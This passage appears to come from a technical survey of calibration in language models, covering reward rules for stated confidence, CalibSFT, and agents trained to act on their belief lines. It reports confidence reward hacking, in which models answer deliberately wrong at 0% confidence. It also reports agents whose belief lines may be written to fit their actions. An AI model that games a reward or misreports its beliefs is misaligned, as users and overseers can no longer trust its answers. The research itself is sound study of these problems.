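In a larger set of measurements, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at intervals and read the logits of the four moves to track which one it preferred. The probability of the move the model eventually chose rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. For a smaller set of decisions, they also asked the model six questions about the current state at each interruption. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed in only 14 of those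 cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, the model still answered all six questions correctly. The move logits evidently changed in response to something other than these beliefs.

Finally, the researchers tested what controls the model's choice of move. When they added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to it every time if its original top move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. They also edited activations from which they could predict how decisive the model was. Pushing these activations towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as an equally large push in a random direction. Replacing the activations of up to 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Information can be easy to decode from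 activations even when editing them there has little effect, though other edits might have worked better.

### Training the report with a scoring rule

Developers can use a proper scoring rule to reward the model for stating a belief accurately, instead of searching for the belief. The choice among proper rules matters in practice. Tan and colleagues arranged several along a spectrum according to whether they penalize overstating confidence less or more than understating it by the same amount. Under one rule on the overconfident side, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.018 points for reporting 90% and 0.024 for reporting 50%. A reward for correctness alone lies at the overconfident end.

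They trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on questions about documents and on math problems. In general, models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, and overconfidence shrank towards the other end of the spectrum. On one math dataset, Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated both with the rule at the underconfident end and with the one in the middle, the Brier score plus a point for correctness. Qwen3-4B was an exception on another math dataset, where many of its responses were in an invalid format. A fully trained model's reported confidence would match its beliefs under any of the strictly proper rules, so the differences between those rules must come from imperfect training.

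The experiments also confirmed that confidence reward hacking happens. When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero. If the reward is instead one point for a correct answer minus twice the Brier penalty, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero, gets a higher reward. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B answered 53% of easy document questions and 10% of hard ones correctly, compared with 63% and 21% when only correctness counted.

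As with answers, reinforcement learning can only reward confidence reports that the model writes. Wang and colleagues show that the update to each number's logit is proportional to how often the model already writes that number. With a KL penalty, the optimum also depends on how often the reference model writes each number. Suppose the true chance is 70%, but the reference model writes "90%" half the time and "70%" one time in a hundred. Under the Brier score with β = 0.1, the soft-optimal model still writes "90%" about 34 times as often as "70%".

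The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 60% of the responses are right, each right one gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%, so the average across all responses is still 60%. The training data contain equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

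Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT on Qwen3-8B, following it with reinforcement learning that used Damani and colleagues' reward. On 2026 AIME problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per response, ECE was 22.71% without CalibSFT and 10.97% with it, and accuracy was about the same. CalibSFT also lowered average ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on eight math benchmarks and from 31.2% to 18.2% on eight benchmarks of other kinds. The model that had learned to report its confidence on math was therefore still far from calibrated on other tasks.

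The confidences that trained models report also vary more than a belief should. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same reward in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* and found that responses with the same answer often had different stated confidences. Some variation is natural if the stated confidence is a sampled action, since the soft optimum spreads probability over several reports.

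Yu and colleagues instead train the model's answers, using a reward that encourages right answers to agree with the model's other responses and wrong answers to disagree with them, so that agreement measures confidence. Averaged over four question sets, ECE for the trained Llama model was 10.8%, compared with 16.3% for stated confidences and 17.3% for agreement among the untrained model's answers. The training makes the answers more informative by changing how the model answers, so it can't show what the model believed beforehand.

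### Training agents to act on their beliefs

An agent can report its beliefs accurately and still not act on them. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, from November 2026, tests agents that gather evidence before answering, such as one that lifts cups to find a hidden object. Before each action, the agent lists the remaining possibilities, as in "Possible: cups 2, 4". Three vision-language models often answered too early. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still named several possibilities, they answered anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and task.

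The training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), uses a simulator to compute the exact probability of each possible answer given the evidence so far. A teacher uses these probabilities to assign values to the available actions, then turns the values into a policy with a softmax. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for its action. With two cups left, the reward is about 0 for lifting one and −7.42 for guessing, even if the guess is right.

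After training, when the evidence was insufficient and an agent's belief line named several possibilities, the agent answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points over three models and three benchmarks, while GRPO with a reward for the final answer lowered it by 1.0 point. The belief lines did not become consistently more accurate. For Qwen3-VL-4B on the training games, the share of lines that listed exactly the remaining possibilities fell from 47% to 41%, so the model had mostly learned to make better use of similar beliefs.

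The reward did not score the belief line, but the researchers trained the line and the action together, so the agent may partly have learned to write lines that suit the action it is about to take. When they rewarded only the belief line, accuracy did not improve on the training games and fell on the other two benchmarks, from 18% to 15% and from 34% to 20%, so better reports did not automatically lead to better actions.

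*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) ties actions more closely to stated beliefs by using two models. One writes claims about the surroundings, labeled from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions from those claims, the goal and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the average success rate in text adventure games to 72.8%, from 58.3% when one model was trained to act directly. The Brier score of the claims improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode as evidence accumulated. The first model's reward also includes success in the game, which could favor claims that lead to good actions over accurate ones.

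### What a disagreement with the answer logits proves

The base model and the probes both suggest that much of the information about truth survives fine-tuning, even when the answer logits are overconfident. Stated confidence agrees less well with either measure unless developers have trained it. But these studies mostly compare averages, and two measures can be equally well calibrated without agreeing on any particular question. If a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, one measure could assign 70% to every answer while another assigns 90% to half of them and 50% to the rest.

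Suppose a fine-tuned model answers A with 99% probability, but a well-calibrated probe or trained report gives A a probability of 70%. The answer probability then can't be a calibrated belief about the same question, given the same information. A soft-optimal model that is 70% sure of A can still answer A 99% of the time, so the gap doesn't mean the model is lying or holds two beliefs.

The disagreement also doesn't prove that the logits are action values. Raising every probability to a power would produce the same disagreement, and a preference for one format might too. The probe might be wrong because it was trained on labels, or the model might hold the information without using it, as in the grid world.

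Testing several questions would be more informative than testing one. For a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.1, the formula derived earlier predicts that fine-tuning shifts the log-odds by 2 on questions where the other measure gives 60%, by 4 where it gives 70%, and by 8 where it gives 90%. A fair test would require taking the other measurement before the model commits to an answer, and using questions whose answers the model did not see in training.
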